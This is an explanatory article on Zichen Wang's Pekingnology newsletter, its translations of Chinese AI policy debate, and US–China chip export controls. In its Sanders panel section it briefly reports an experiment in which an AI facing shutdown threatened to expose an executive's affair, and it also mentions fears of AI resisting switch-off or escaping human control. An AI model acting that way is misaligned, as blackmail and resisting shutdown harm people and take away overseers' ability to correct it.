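# Zichen Wang's Pekingnology and its translations of Chinese debate on AI

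## Who Zichen Wang is and how Pekingnology is made

Pekingnology is an English-language newsletter about China. Zichen Wang founded it in May 2020, when he was a reporter for China's state news agency, Xinhua, and he still edits it, now from Beijing. It covers policy debates in China and US–China relations, according to The Wire China's *Wang Zichen on Bridging the Understanding Gap Between the U.S. and China* (2024). Many posts are English translations of Chinese texts, with an introduction by the editors. In others, Wang gives his own opinions on topics ranging from Chinese technology companies to foreign press coverage of China.

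People who follow AI policy come across the newsletter because much of what influential Chinese figures say about AI appears only in Chinese, in places where few foreigners look. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University professor who chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance, gave a speech in 2026 on what society needs to make use of AI, and a Tsinghua institute published the text on its WeChat blog. Cai Fang, one of the country's best-known labour economists, set out a response to AI-driven job losses on the front page of Study Times, a newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School. Wang's newsletter published both in English, as *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026) and *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (2026).

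### From Xinhua to a Beijing think tank

Wang joined Xinhua after earning a bachelor's degree in Shandong in 2011 and stayed for over 11 years. He was posted to Harbin, Jinan and Beijing, according to ChinaFile, and spent 29 months in Brussels covering the European Union. He started Pekingnology there as a personal project. Wang says it developed "within China's state apparatus without official approval", when US-China relations were at a historic low and Western readers were increasingly suspicious of anyone with a state background.

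For almost two and a half years, then, Wang ran the newsletter on the side while working as a state-media journalist. The claim that it lacked approval comes from Wang himself. CSIS's *A New Generation of Chinese Intellectuals*, a podcast page from a Washington think tank, also describes it as a personal project, but in a speaker biography, which speakers usually supply themselves. The same biography credits Wang with many internal awards from Xinhua and the Chinese authorities. Wang attended a Salzburg Global programme in February 2024, and the organisation's *China's Communication Strategies for International Engagement* later reported his denial that the newsletters belong to any state-run campaign.

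In October 2022 Wang left Xinhua for the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a think tank in Beijing, as research fellow and director for international communications. He took a year's leave from July 2024 to earn a master's degree in public policy at Princeton, on a full fellowship from the university's policy school, and then returned to CCG. He has been its Deputy Secretary-General since December 2025. Many biographies still give his older titles. Bruegel's *Zichen Wang*, a page on the Brussels think tank's site, lists him as a research fellow, and CISS's *Bridging the Narrative* (2025), a Tsinghua podcast page dated 30 December 2025, gives only the communications title. His current title makes him one of CCG's senior officers, which matters here because he is the source of several of the statements about CCG that follow.

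Wang writes that he brought Pekingnology to CCG under an agreement that he remains its editor, and that CCG takes no position on the issues raised in it. He also edits two newsletters that belong to the think tank, CCG Update and The East is Read. The East is Read draws mostly on mainland Chinese sources and carries the same disclaimer. Its associate editor since July 2023 has been Yuxuan Jia, who came to CCG straight from Beijing Foreign Studies University. Material moves between the newsletters, so a post listed on Pekingnology may be hosted on The East is Read.

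CCG's disclaimer is about endorsement, and Pekingnology still regularly publishes the think tank's material. Its *Sitemap* (2026) lists everything it posted from January to mid-November 2026. Thirteen titles begin with the name of Henry Huiyao Wang, CCG's president, and the list also includes transcripts of CCG events and invitations to them.

CCG describes itself as non-governmental. Henry Huiyao Wang and Mable Lu Miao founded it in 2008, and it holds special consultative status with the United Nations Economic and Social Council. The Beijing Municipal Government's *China Globalization Think Tank Foundation* (2024) calls it a "social think tank", the usual Chinese label for one outside government bodies. Zichen Wang writes that the Chinese government has no budget for CCG. According to him, its funding comes from company and individual donations and grants, and from research, convening,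 training and publishing for "public and private sectors". Public bodies could therefore be paying clients even though CCG has no line in the state budget. All of this information comes from CCG, its staff or the city government, and how independent such a think tank can be is disputed.

### How a translated post comes together

Wang "locates, highlights, summarizes, translates, and annotates" Chinese policy discussions, according to *Zichen Wang*, his biography on the website of FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute. Locating them is probably the hardest of these tasks to do from abroad, because anyone can now paste a Chinese page into a chatbot, but they must first know that the page exists and that its author is influential.

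News abroad often prompts Pekingnology's choice of what to translate. On 27 January 2025, with Nvidia's shares down 13.5% over the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Wang remarked that perhaps only two first-person accounts from the company existed, both interviews with its founder. Another newsletter, ChinaTalk, had already translated them. Wang thought two were not enough and turned to a June 2020 conversation between the columnist Zhu Ang and Lu Zhengzhe, chief executive of High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed DeepSeek. Pekingnology published it as *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*, with a warning from Wang that Lu was not DeepSeek's founder. When the newsletter translated an interview that Xue had given to People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, the editors tied it to reports that China and the United States would hold talks on AI safety in mid-September. Their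 introduction, in Pekingnology (2026), presents the interview as a guide to how a prominent Chinese scholar thinks about the risks of AI.

The next step is an English draft, which Wang says AI, especially ChatGPT, often produces and which then gets "rigorous human review, correction, and editing". He does not say who does the checking or whether a second person compares the English with the Chinese line by line. Bylines give some idea of who is involved. In Pekingnology's listing for October and early November 2026, Jia and Zhu Yutao share the credit for a post on social security, and both join Wang on one about public investment. Posts do not usually include a note on how the draft was made, and there is none with Xue's speech or Cai's article, so it is safest to assume that a machine wrote the first version of any recent translation and a person then went over it. Posts from the first two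 and a half years must have been drafted differently, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

The editors then write an introduction, which can be as useful to a foreign reader as the translation. In introducing Cai's article, they explain that a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences held the rank of a vice minister, and that the school behind Study Times is the country's leading institution for training senior party and government officials. An American or European reader who didn't know this could easily take the piece for an ordinary newspaper column by an academic, rather than advice from someone of official standing in a paper that officials are likely to see. The introduction also gives the publication date and summarizes Cai's proposals in a paragraph.

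Below the introduction, a post usually gives the original headline in Chinese characters, then an English version of it and the full translation. In the posts on Xue, Cai and Lu, the Chinese headline separates the editors' material above it from the source's text below. This matters most in the High-Flyer post, which has a long introduction. Before the interview with Lu begins, Wang explains why he chose it, summarises it over several paragraphs, quotes The Wall Street Journal at length on a crackdown on quantitative trading and adds a political joke of his own. A reader who quotes from this part is quoting Wang or the Journal. The Chinese headline and the named source also let readers of Chinese look up the original.

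Round-ups of several sources are harder to read in this way. In *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative* (Pekingnology, February 2023), Wang gathered reactions to ChatGPT from officials and academics. Two officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology, including the minister, speak at length in the first person. A summariser paraphrases most of what several of the academics said ("Yu believes that..."), with only a sentence or two in quotation marks.

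Wang also inserts his own objections into that post, in square brackets that begin with his first name. He was translating a forthcoming paper by Zhou Ting and Pu Cheng of the Communication University of China, who warned that ChatGPT could serve as a weapon in "cognitive warfare". As evidence of a double standard, they cited an exchange circulating on Chinese social media in which ChatGPT supposedly said that the United States could shoot down a stray Chinese civilian balloon, but that China could not shoot down an American one. Wang asked ChatGPT the same question and could not reproduce that answer. The paper also cited the security news site Dark Reading for a claim that hackers were using ChatGPT to steal data from Microsoft, PayPal, Google and Netflix. Wang looked up the report and found no such claim in it. The first correction is the weaker of the two, because a chatbot may answer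 the same question differently on another day. Wang placed both corrections beside the passages they addressed and left the paper's text unchanged.

Sometimes the original author takes part as well. The editors wrote that Xue "kindly reviewed and revised" the translation of his speech. Cai authorised *Cai Fang: theorising AI's impact on China's employment future* (2026), The East is Read's translation of an extract from his book on AI and employment, but that doesn't imply he checked it. The translations of Cai's Study Times article and Xue's interview with People's Daily have no note about the author's involvement. An author's review should catch mistakes of meaning, but it also lets the author improve on what he said. Where the English of Xue's speech differs from the Chinese, Xue may have made the change himself, so it isn't necessarily a translator's mistake.

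### ChatGPT in Wang's own commentary

Wang describes a different procedure for his opinion pieces. "I almost always develop all the points myself and the logic connecting them," he writes. ChatGPT then helps turn the points into a readable draft, and polishes and copy-edits the language. Wang checks and edits every piece. He uses ChatGPT because English is not his first language and he thinks responsible use of AI makes his wording more precise and fluent. He concedes that some readers find the prose "AI-generated" in places, but says the ideas, judgments and final editorial decisions remain his.

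Outsiders can't check this claim as easily as they can check the translations. Anyone with good Chinese can compare a translated speech with its source and find the mistakes the machine or the editor made, but a commentary has no earlier text to compare it with, and "almost always" allows for exceptions. It is sensible to credit Wang with the argument of a piece but to be wary of relying much on a single adjective or a shade of tone, which may be ChatGPT's. Some wording is presumably his own, such as the "LOL" that ends the introduction to the High-Flyer interview.

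### The kinds of post, and how often AI comes up

Some posts reproduce official texts. In November 2024 Wang set the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, or published summary, of a meeting between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden next to the White House's. Readers can see from such a post what each government wanted on record. Others translate speeches, articles and interviews that give the views of a named person, such as Xue, Cai or Lu, who may or may not be speaking for an institution.

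Transcripts are a third staple. They include one of the foreign minister, Wang Yi, at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, and many from CCG's own events. A May 2026 post, *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, reports what Xue and Zeng Yi said at a discussion the US senator had convened on Capitol Hill. Zichen Wang also publishes his own commentary, such as an April 2025 review of what he saw as troubled science reporting at the South China Morning Post and an October 2026 piece on an alleged influencer-marketing brief for the Chinese AI model Kimi.

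Readers can't reliably tell from the byline which kind of post they are reading. Four of the twelve posts that Pekingnology listed between 12 October and 2 November 2026 carried Wang's name alone. Two of these were commentaries on Chinese technology companies. Of the other two, one relayed the views of China's ambassador to the Philippines, and the other relayed four messages that a criminal-defence lawyer had shared.

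Pekingnology occasionally covers AI. Of the 163 titles on its 2026 sitemap, 14 are clearly about AI, including one that advertises a study tour. Six of the 14 name a Chinese scholar or a Huawei executive, and two name CCG's president. The other titles cover subjects such as government debt, Taiwan, farmers' pensions, Confucius Institutes and unheated villages in Hebei. Some posts on other subjects also discuss AI, such as one on the pharmaceutical industry by the health economist Gordon G. Liu.

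Other translators cover AI more consistently than Pekingnology does. Jeff Ding, in *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, describes his newsletter ChinAI as "(sometimes) weekly" translations of Chinese writing on AI and related topics. DigiChina (2025), a Stanford project, translates and analyses Chinese sources on technology policy, and someone who needs the text of a Chinese data law would go there first. Pekingnology has more writing on AI by people who specialise in other fields. Cai, for instance, has spent his career working on wages, pensions and migration, and his article treats AI mainly as a reason to widen the welfare state.

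## DeepSeek, Nvidia chips and Wang's own views on the technology rivalry in 2025

On 27 January 2025, the day Wang published the High-Flyer interview, investors were selling American technology shares because of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nvidia's shares lost nearly 18% in a sell-off that wiped out about $1 trillion in market value, according to the Asia Society Policy Institute's *The DeepSeek Moment*. Wang wrote that DeepSeek had kept silent for a month and that neither foreign reporters nor China's biggest state outlets had got inside the company.

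The two interviews that Wang thought too few were with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Yu Lili of Waves, a media brand within the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, had published them in May 2023 and July 2024. Besides ChinaTalk's translations, the newsletter Recode China AI published its own version of the first interview on the same day as Wang's post, so another translation would have added little. Lu Zhengzhe's 2020 interview described DeepSeek's parent company instead.

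### What High-Flyer's chief executive said

Lu described High-Flyer as a fund that leaves its trading to software. It fed neural networks market prices, trading volumes, macroeconomic data, and "alternative" data that it had structured. The networks predicted how share prices would change over a set period, and the firm built its portfolios from the predictions. Lu thought this worked well in China because so many small investors there trade on emotion and leave patterns in the prices. He expected the profits to shrink as institutions replaced these investors.

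His figures on staff and spending add detail about DeepSeek's origins. High-Flyer had a development team of 120, more than half of them specialists in AI, IT or research, and no traditional portfolio managers. Over three years it had invested nearly 200 million yuan (roughly $28 million at the time) in its computing systems, more than half of it in hardware. It had built a supercomputing cluster and set up an AI lab. High-Flyer put about 70% of its annual revenue back into research and development. Lu admitted that the computing investment might not pay off immediately.

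So about three years before DeepSeek appeared, its future parent already had a computing cluster and a staff of AI engineers, and was funding long-term research from its own revenue. Lu also stressed that the team was home-grown. Its founders had started experimenting with automated trading as students in 2008, whereas the founders or technical teams of most Chinese rivals had worked at established firms abroad. Liang similarly said in the 2024 interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from overseas. ChinaTalk adds that High-Flyer funds DeepSeek entirely.

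Wang goes further and calls High-Flyer "the prototype of DeepSeek", a stronger claim than the interview supports. Lu was talking about models that predict share prices, and he had an obvious interest in making his fund look advanced. He did not mention language models or name the chips in his cluster, and nothing he said in 2020 explains how DeepSeek later trained its models or what the training cost. By 2024 Yu was saying that DeepSeek had a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and ChinaTalk reported an analyst's guess that it had access to more than 50,000 of a newer generation, so most of the hardware that mattered for DeepSeek probably came after the interview.

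Wang writes in his introduction that High-Flyer had broadened its strategies "to manage over 50 billion yuan in assets", which is easy to misread as the amount it managed. In the translation below, Lu says that the strategies *could* handle that much. High-Flyer actually managed more than 20 billion yuan.

### Who would take the credit

Wang wrote in his introduction that the Chinese government had spent the past year cracking down on quantitative trading, the business that funded DeepSeek. A March 2024 Wall Street Journal article he quoted reported that High-Flyer's funds had lost an average of 9.5% that year. He compared the crackdown to the government's campaign against video games. Some people in China blamed that campaign for the lack of a Chinese Nvidia, because no planner would have guessed that gaming hardware would become a strategic asset.

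Wang then predicted that "China hawks in the West" and the Chinese government would probably both now claim that Beijing had been cultivating High-Flyer and DeepSeek all along, a story he thought was wrong.

Liang's account supports Wang's version of the history. Asked in 2024 about raising capital, he said that money had never been a problem for DeepSeek, but bans on shipments of advanced chips were. However, he was describing his own company, and an absence of state funding would not rule out other kinds of help.

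It is less clear whether the forecast came true. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, is the kind of hawk Wang had in mind. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Moolenaar (2025) objected to the sale of a stronger Nvidia chip and cited a press report that DeepSeek was using banned ones. He complained there that DeepSeek had got round American rules, which is different from calling it Beijing's creation. In China, Xi Jinping included Liang in a meeting with private entrepreneurs in February 2025. This showed public support for a company that had already succeeded, but it falls short of claiming that the state helped build it. Neither case fits the forecast well, though two cases are too few to refute it.

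### Export controls and the H20

The bans that Liang complained about are US export controls, which restrict the chips and chipmaking tools that companies may sell to China. Liang estimated that China's best developers needed twice the computing power of the world's best because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. By his estimate, then, they needed four times the computing power for the same result, so a shortage of chips hurts them more than it would hurt an American rival.

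Nvidia responded to the rules by designing weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits, including the H20. The H20's high memory bandwidth let it fetch stored data quickly, which made it good at inference, or running a model that has already been trained. In July 2025, most people in the Chinese industry still considered it the best value for inference, according to *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, an article in Geopolitechs, another newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

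The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. Nvidia announced the approval on 14 July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. On 15 July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision to Reuters: "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." He was referring to the agreement under which China would resume shipments of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets. Geopolitechs noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also tied the chip to the rare-earth talks. China's foreign ministry declined on 15 July to comment on an individual company and repeated its general objection to using trade and technology as weapons.

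Three days later the Chinese commerce ministry published a fuller answer. Wang (2025) translated it in full the same day in *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*. Under the headline he wrote that Beijing had clarified that its deal with Washington "didn't include" the chip, disputing Lutnick's comments.

The ministry worded its position more carefully. When an interviewer asked about US officials' claim that the approval was part of the trade negotiations, the ministry replied that the two sides had settled a "London framework" after talks there, and that China was approving export applications that met its legal criteria. It said that in early July the United States had "reciprocally lifted" the restrictions discussed in London, and had "now taken the initiative to announce" that it would authorise H20 sales. The ministry did not say that the H20 lay outside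 the deal, and it did not name Lutnick.

Wang bases his reading on the order of events and the phrase "taken the initiative". If, by early July, the United States had already lifted the restrictions discussed in London, an approval announced in the middle of the month looks separate from those talks. This inference is sensible, and if the ministry agreed with Lutnick, it could have said so. But the ministry might have chosen the same words to avoid owing Washington a concession for the chips, whatever the negotiators had said in London. Wang's post does not include the text of the London agreement, so readers can't use the post to check either government's account.

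Wang's inference soon circulated as Beijing's own statement. Geopolitechs shared the post and told readers that Beijing "has clarified" that lifting the ban was not part of the London deal. In December, Caixin Global's *Nvidia Welcomes US Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) described permission to sell the H20 as explicit leverage in the talks on tariffs and rare earths. Both accounts can be true, because Washington could have used the chip as leverage without making it a term of the London agreement. It is more accurate to quote the ministry's sentence and attribute the inference to Wang.

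His introduction, which covers the quarrel over the H20, also leaves out the half of the ministry's answer that concerns Huawei. The interviewer had raised a second American claim, that Huawei and other Chinese firms already made equivalent chips and that Washington did not want China to replace imports completely. The ministry did not say whether Huawei's chips were as good as the H20. It attacked US guidelines issued in May on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which it said rested on "unfounded pretexts". Lim (2025) reported in Fortune that the United States had warned that using Ascend chips could break its export controls, arguing that Huawei relied on American processes to design and make them.

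Many Chinese readers cared more about Huawei. In comments that Geopolitechs collected, some argued that Washington had relaxed the ban only because Chinese chips had caught up, and wanted China to reject Nvidia altogether. Pekingnology has covered Huawei only occasionally. One of the most popular posts listed on its front page is about an August 2022 memo in which Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, warned that a global recession threatened the company's survival.

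Beijing's attitude to the H20 soon hardened. China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over security concerns, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained "backdoors", Caixin Global reported. By late September the regulator had again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a written discussion among China specialists. One contributor thought Beijing might be accepting a short-term loss in AI capability to build a domestic industry, or might be pressing Washington for better chips.

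On 8 December 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia export a better chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue, according to Angela Wang and Isabella Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy*. In January 2026 Beijing let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order about 400,000 of them, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. But on 24 February a US official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, Bloomberg Government reported in *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing later that year brought no major breakthrough on technology, the sociologist Junmin Wang wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and US control over high-end AI chips remained strict.

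### Wang's own position

In the H20 post, Wang interprets a ministry but does not say what he thinks of export controls. His opinions on the rivalry are easier to find in *US-China Trade Negotiations*, a 2026 interview with the US-China Business Council, an association of American companies that trade with China. He wants the two economies to stay entangled, and he wants Washington to restrict Chinese business only where it can name a specific danger.

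Wang argues that a Chinese name somewhere in a supply chain should not be enough to block an investment project in the United States. He proposes that Washington ask whether the arrangement gives Chinese actors control of a critical point in the chain, privileged access to sensitive data, or lasting influence through software, networks or remote updates. If it gives them none of these, he thinks there should at least be room to consider the project, with audits and limits on remote access. He accepts that some American resistance rests on "legitimate concerns" and that Washington may draw hard lines around military uses and critical infrastructure.

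Wang's test is useful for car and battery factories, which are among his examples. It would be much less useful for advanced AI chips, because the American worry there is what China could do with the product, and none of his three questions addresses that. He mostly describes American limits on technology as Beijing sees them, with the United States wanting access to China's market while restricting Chinese access to American technology. He calls the relationship "commercially interdependent but institutionally asymmetric" and attributes that view to China.

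Wang also departs from the official line. Asked about the barriers that foreign firms face in China, he blames part of the problem on worsening relations with Washington but much of it on China's own unfinished reforms. He names excessive administrative intervention, local protectionism and the privileges of state-owned companies, and says most private Chinese firms suffer from them too.

Wang most likely argued again in 2025 that two-way investment could help American reindustrialisation. ChinaFile lists him among the participants in *Chips and Soybeans*, and the contribution about TikTok, which makes this argument, is probably his. Its author calls renewed interdependence possibly the "least bad outcome" for both countries and suggests that Trump may be the American leader most able to achieve it. The author also argues that TikTok matters far less to Beijing than Huawei or the "real economy"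 of semiconductors and electric vehicles, and is at most a bargaining chip.

Like the H20 post, the TikTok contribution depends on a close reading of official language. Bessent had said that China got "the promise of things that won't happen" in the TikTok talks. The contributor asks whether this amounted to a ceasefire in the trade war but doesn't answer. Wang might have treated the ministry's sentence about the H20 the same way.

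By 2026 Wang saw rough deterrence between Washington and Beijing, since each had learned in 2025 that the other could quickly inflict economic pain that was hard to bear. He thought this could preserve the trade truce if both sides kept other disputes out of it. He worried most that Washington would treat more and more ordinary Chinese business abroad as a security threat. He was more hopeful about trade than about the relationship as a whole.

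Very little of this concerns AI, and none of it concerns AI safety. The published description of the Asia Society Policy Institute's May 2025 podcast, *Zichen Wang on the Evolving U.S.-China Relations*, lists as topics the state of the relationship a month after Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs and the value of contacts between ordinary people, with no mention of AI. In the 2026 interview, Wang does not discuss the risks of advanced AI systems or whether the two countries are in an AI race. Xue Lan rejects the idea that they are.

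The only question about AI in that interview was how Beijing would reconcile heavy investment in the technology with high youth unemployment. Wang answered that, for Beijing, staying near the technological frontier outweighs the worry about displaced workers. He traced this to historical memory, the wish for self-reliance, an attachment to industrial strength and the belief that technological leadership makes the country safer. He said officials seem to be betting that new industries will eventually absorb much of the disruption, but he did not say whether he thought the bet was a good one. Cai Fang's call for a wider welfare state suggests one reason to doubt it.

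## Chinese scholars on AI risk and US–China talks, 2024 to 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and each government published its own account of the meeting. In Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, Wang printed the two accounts one after the other, with a one-sentence introduction and no commentary.

The two governments' accounts overlap a good deal on AI. Both governments call their dialogue on the subject "candid and constructive" and mention that they co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. They also use the same words to record that the presidents saw a need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

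The American version said more about the dangers of AI. In it, the two leaders also affirmed the need to "address the risks of AI systems" and improve AI safety, and stressed the need for prudence with military AI. China's foreign ministry included none of this. The American text lists "artificial intelligence-related risks" among the areas of recent cooperation, while the Chinese text lists only "AI". The ministry did quote Xi calling AI a global challenge, alongside climate change.

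It is safer to write that the White House said Xi had agreed to be cautious about military AI, and that Beijing's text left this out. Someone who had read only the American text could easily report the agreement as fact. The omission isn't a denial, since a readout is a summary and the presidents may well have discussed the point. The nuclear sentence is better supported because both governments published it, but it is narrow. It covers the decision to use the weapons, and leaves open whether AI may run early-warning systems or advise the people who decide. The sentence doesn't mention AI, but readers take it as a commitment about AI because both governments put it in their paragraph on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) is still online, and this original is the better version of the American text to quote.

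*China-US launch AI dialogue*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China, traces the nuclear statement to official talks on AI in May 2024. The two governments then did not formally discuss AI risks for two years.

### The Sanders panel

They had still not resumed when Senator Bernie Sanders held his discussion on Capitol Hill, about two weeks before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, took part with two scholars who joined from China at seven in the morning. One was Xue Lan. The other was Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. (Pekingnology gives the date as "Friday (April 30)", but 30 April was a Thursday. The editors may have mixed up Washington's date and Beijing's.)

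The post has the Chinese scholars' remarks first and the full transcript below. Everyone spoke English, so nothing was translated, but the full transcript is still useful for context. Sanders opened by asking whether scientists exaggerate when they give AI a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. In the selected remarks, Zeng replies, "Well, I should agree", and it isn't clear with what. The full transcript shows that Tegmark had just put the risk much higher than 20%.

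Zeng gave no number of his own, but said there is no scientific evidence that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so. He also mentioned a statement on stopping superintelligence that he, Xue and Tegmark had supported.

Existing systems worry him too, because people misjudge them. He said companies encourage the public to think that AI understands things and may even have feelings, and one journalist refused to believe him when he said it had no feelings. AI could escape human control, he said, if people hand decisions over to it and can't tell when or how to step in. The speed at which AI processes information makes stepping in harder.

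Zeng also doubts, on the basis of mathematical logic, that anyone can build a perfectly safe AI. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to find a formal foundation for mathematics that was complete (every true statement has a proof), consistent (no contradictions) and decidable (a mechanical procedure can tell which statements have proofs). Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that this was impossible. Zeng concluded that "mathematically provably 100% safe AI may not apply" and that researchers should make AI as safe as they can before building anything more powerful.

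The argument is less rigorous than it sounds. Gödel's and Turing's results rule out a method that settles every case, but engineers can and do prove things about particular programs. A bigger obstacle is probably that nobody can yet define "safe" precisely enough to prove that a general-purpose AI is safe. Zeng's practical advice makes sense either way.

Zeng offered his idea of AI as a mirror in reply to Tegmark, who had described an experiment in which an AI was about to be shut down. It found in the company's emails that the chief executive responsible was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. Zeng said that such behaviour comes from people, because AI learns from human data. His institute's ForesightSafety Bench project had identified 94 classes of AI safety threat and found a counterpart for each in human society. His account explains the blackmail well. It works less well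 for Krueger's main fear, that a system would resist being switched off simply because it could not then finish its task, since a machine could work that out without any human example.

Zeng was nevertheless the most hopeful of the four. Krueger expected superintelligent AI to treat humans as humans have treated the species they drove extinct. Zeng "respectfully" disagreed. He wanted people to set AI a better example by treating other animals better, which might lead to a "super altruistic" AI in a "symbiotic society". He acknowledged that this would take a scientific breakthrough, but did not say what kind.

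### Agile governance and "safe zones"

Xue talked mostly about institutions. He told Sanders that international efforts on AI, from the summits that began in Britain in 2023 to the UN's scientific panel, were "fragmented" and had not been very effective. He gave three reasons. The risks are uncertain, so governments don't know what they are preparing for. Technology changes faster than rules. And geopolitics makes it hard for the major AI countries to design safeguards together.

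His answer to the speed problem is what he calls agile governance. A government should act quickly, even if its rules are incomplete or inaccurate, and fix them later. Regulators and companies should "stop playing the game of cat and mouse" and look for risks together. The state should avoid heavy punishment unless there is clear danger to the public interest.

Xue said China had built its system in layers, starting with general principles, then adding laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and then rules for particular technologies such as generative AI. Companies added voluntary safety commitments. Zeng mentioned that ten ministries had recently restricted chatbots that imitate people from forming close relationships with children.

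Xue admitted "weaknesses and problems here and there", but he gave no examples of them or of harms the rules had prevented. He chairs the expert committee that drew up the principles, so he was partly describing his own work. Nobody on the panel asked about censorship. One reader complained beneath the post that the speakers had ignored the risk of political elites using AI to entrench their power, and pointed out that AI in China is under political control.

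Near the end, Xue called the idea of a US–China AI race "inaccurate", because a disruptive innovation from elsewhere could change the field entirely. He preferred to describe a global race to build the best model that is also safe and reliable. He wanted the two countries to look for "safe zones" where their interests coincide, and proposed joint work on safety standards, technology and protocols. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," he said. He also wanted China and the United States to help poorer countries gain access to AI.

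Other Chinese specialists made narrower proposals that May, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua also attacked the race narrative, but thought a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She suggested exchanges on how to test models, and a channel for reporting incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the Lima statement to other nuclear powers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not accept risk assessments that the United States had defined alone.

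### The American objections

Wang's introduction gives one sentence to each of three hostile reactions to the panel. Fox News reported that Sanders was under scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese "officials" in AI governance. A Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, but Wang does not include its reasoning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

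Xue and Zeng are academics, so "officials" is not quite right. The word has some basis, though, because both sit on a national committee that advises on AI governance, and Sanders introduced them as members of it.

The panellists had already addressed a similar objection at the event. Krueger said "what about China?" was one of the two replies he heard most often when he argued for slowing down. He answered that Washington had never seriously asked Beijing to stop, so nobody could know that it would refuse. Tegmark compared the situation with nuclear arms control. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other, he said, but each knew that the other did not want to commit suicide. If whoever builds superintelligence first loses control of it, neither government has a reason to win that race.

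This depends on both governments believing that they would lose control. A government that expected to keep control would still want to get there first, and less powerful AI also brings military and economic advantages. None of the four explained how either country would check that the other had stopped. They did not answer Bessent's point about standards either, because Xue proposed developing them jointly, which is what Bessent objected to. But Bessent did not oppose all talks. Later in May, he called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the Beijing summit.

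### Xue at Tsinghua

Xue's other major text in the newsletter is a speech at a Tsinghua conference on the digital economy, in which he asked how society could make better use of AI. The Chinese text appeared on 30 July, and Pekingnology published its translation in August.

Xue was arguing against technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. People who think this way expect better models to bring growth by themselves. He replied that large-scale adoption was still the exception outside a few sectors. For years there had been reports that AI could read medical images better than doctors, but nobody had settled who would be responsible for a mistake. Officials in California told him that driverless lorries were technically ready for long-distance routes, but they expected slow adoption because the drivers' unions were strongly opposed.

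Xue's main example is the car. For the first decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were toys for the rich. Between about 1910 and 1945 they became part of a system. Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300, governments built roads, and filling stations, car loans, insurance, driving licences and traffic laws followed. (Xue dates the Model T's introduction to 1913, but Ford launched it in 1908.) After the Second World War, cars moved American families to the suburbs, and the need for oil changed international politics. Xue compares today's large language models to early car engines, which had little use without the system around them.

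Xue thinks AI needs three kinds of infrastructure, which together make up what he calls a sociotechnical system. The first is physical and includes chips, data centres, networks and electricity. The second is institutional. Institutions have to settle who owns data and who is liable when a system fails, and they have to audit and certify AI systems. The third is organisational and cultural. Companies have to redesign their work around AI, with people keeping the final say, and the public needs enough trust and education to use it. He counts the Chinese public's generally favourable view of AI as an advantage.

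The car is a good example of why a working invention can take decades to matter, but it is a weaker guide to timing, because much of AI's infrastructure, such as the internet and smartphones, existed before the models did. A determinist could accept most of Xue's examples and reply that unions and liability law only delay a technology. To refute this, Xue needs cases where society changed what the technology became. He offers a few, such as banks steering AI towards managing risk and the EU's privacy law limiting what data developers can use, but he says far less about them.

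### Two texts by the same scholar

On the Sanders panel, Xue talked about shared danger and rejected the idea of a US–China race. At Tsinghua, he said that countries with the right infrastructure, institutions and culture would gain "a genuine advantage in this long-term competition", and that such a system would help China move from following technology to shaping it. He did not mention catastrophic risk there. The editors' subtitle goes further, referring to "the winners of the AI era".

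The circumstances explain much of the difference between what Xue told the Americans and what he said at Tsinghua, so it doesn't necessarily mean that he told the Americans what they wanted to hear and gave his real views only to the Chinese. Sanders asked about extinction, nuclear war and regulation, and Xue answered briefly in a second language, for an American audience. At Tsinghua he chose his own theme, to suit a conference about the economy, and later revised the English text. He also discussed AI risks in his interview with People's Daily, so he doesn't talk about them only to foreigners.

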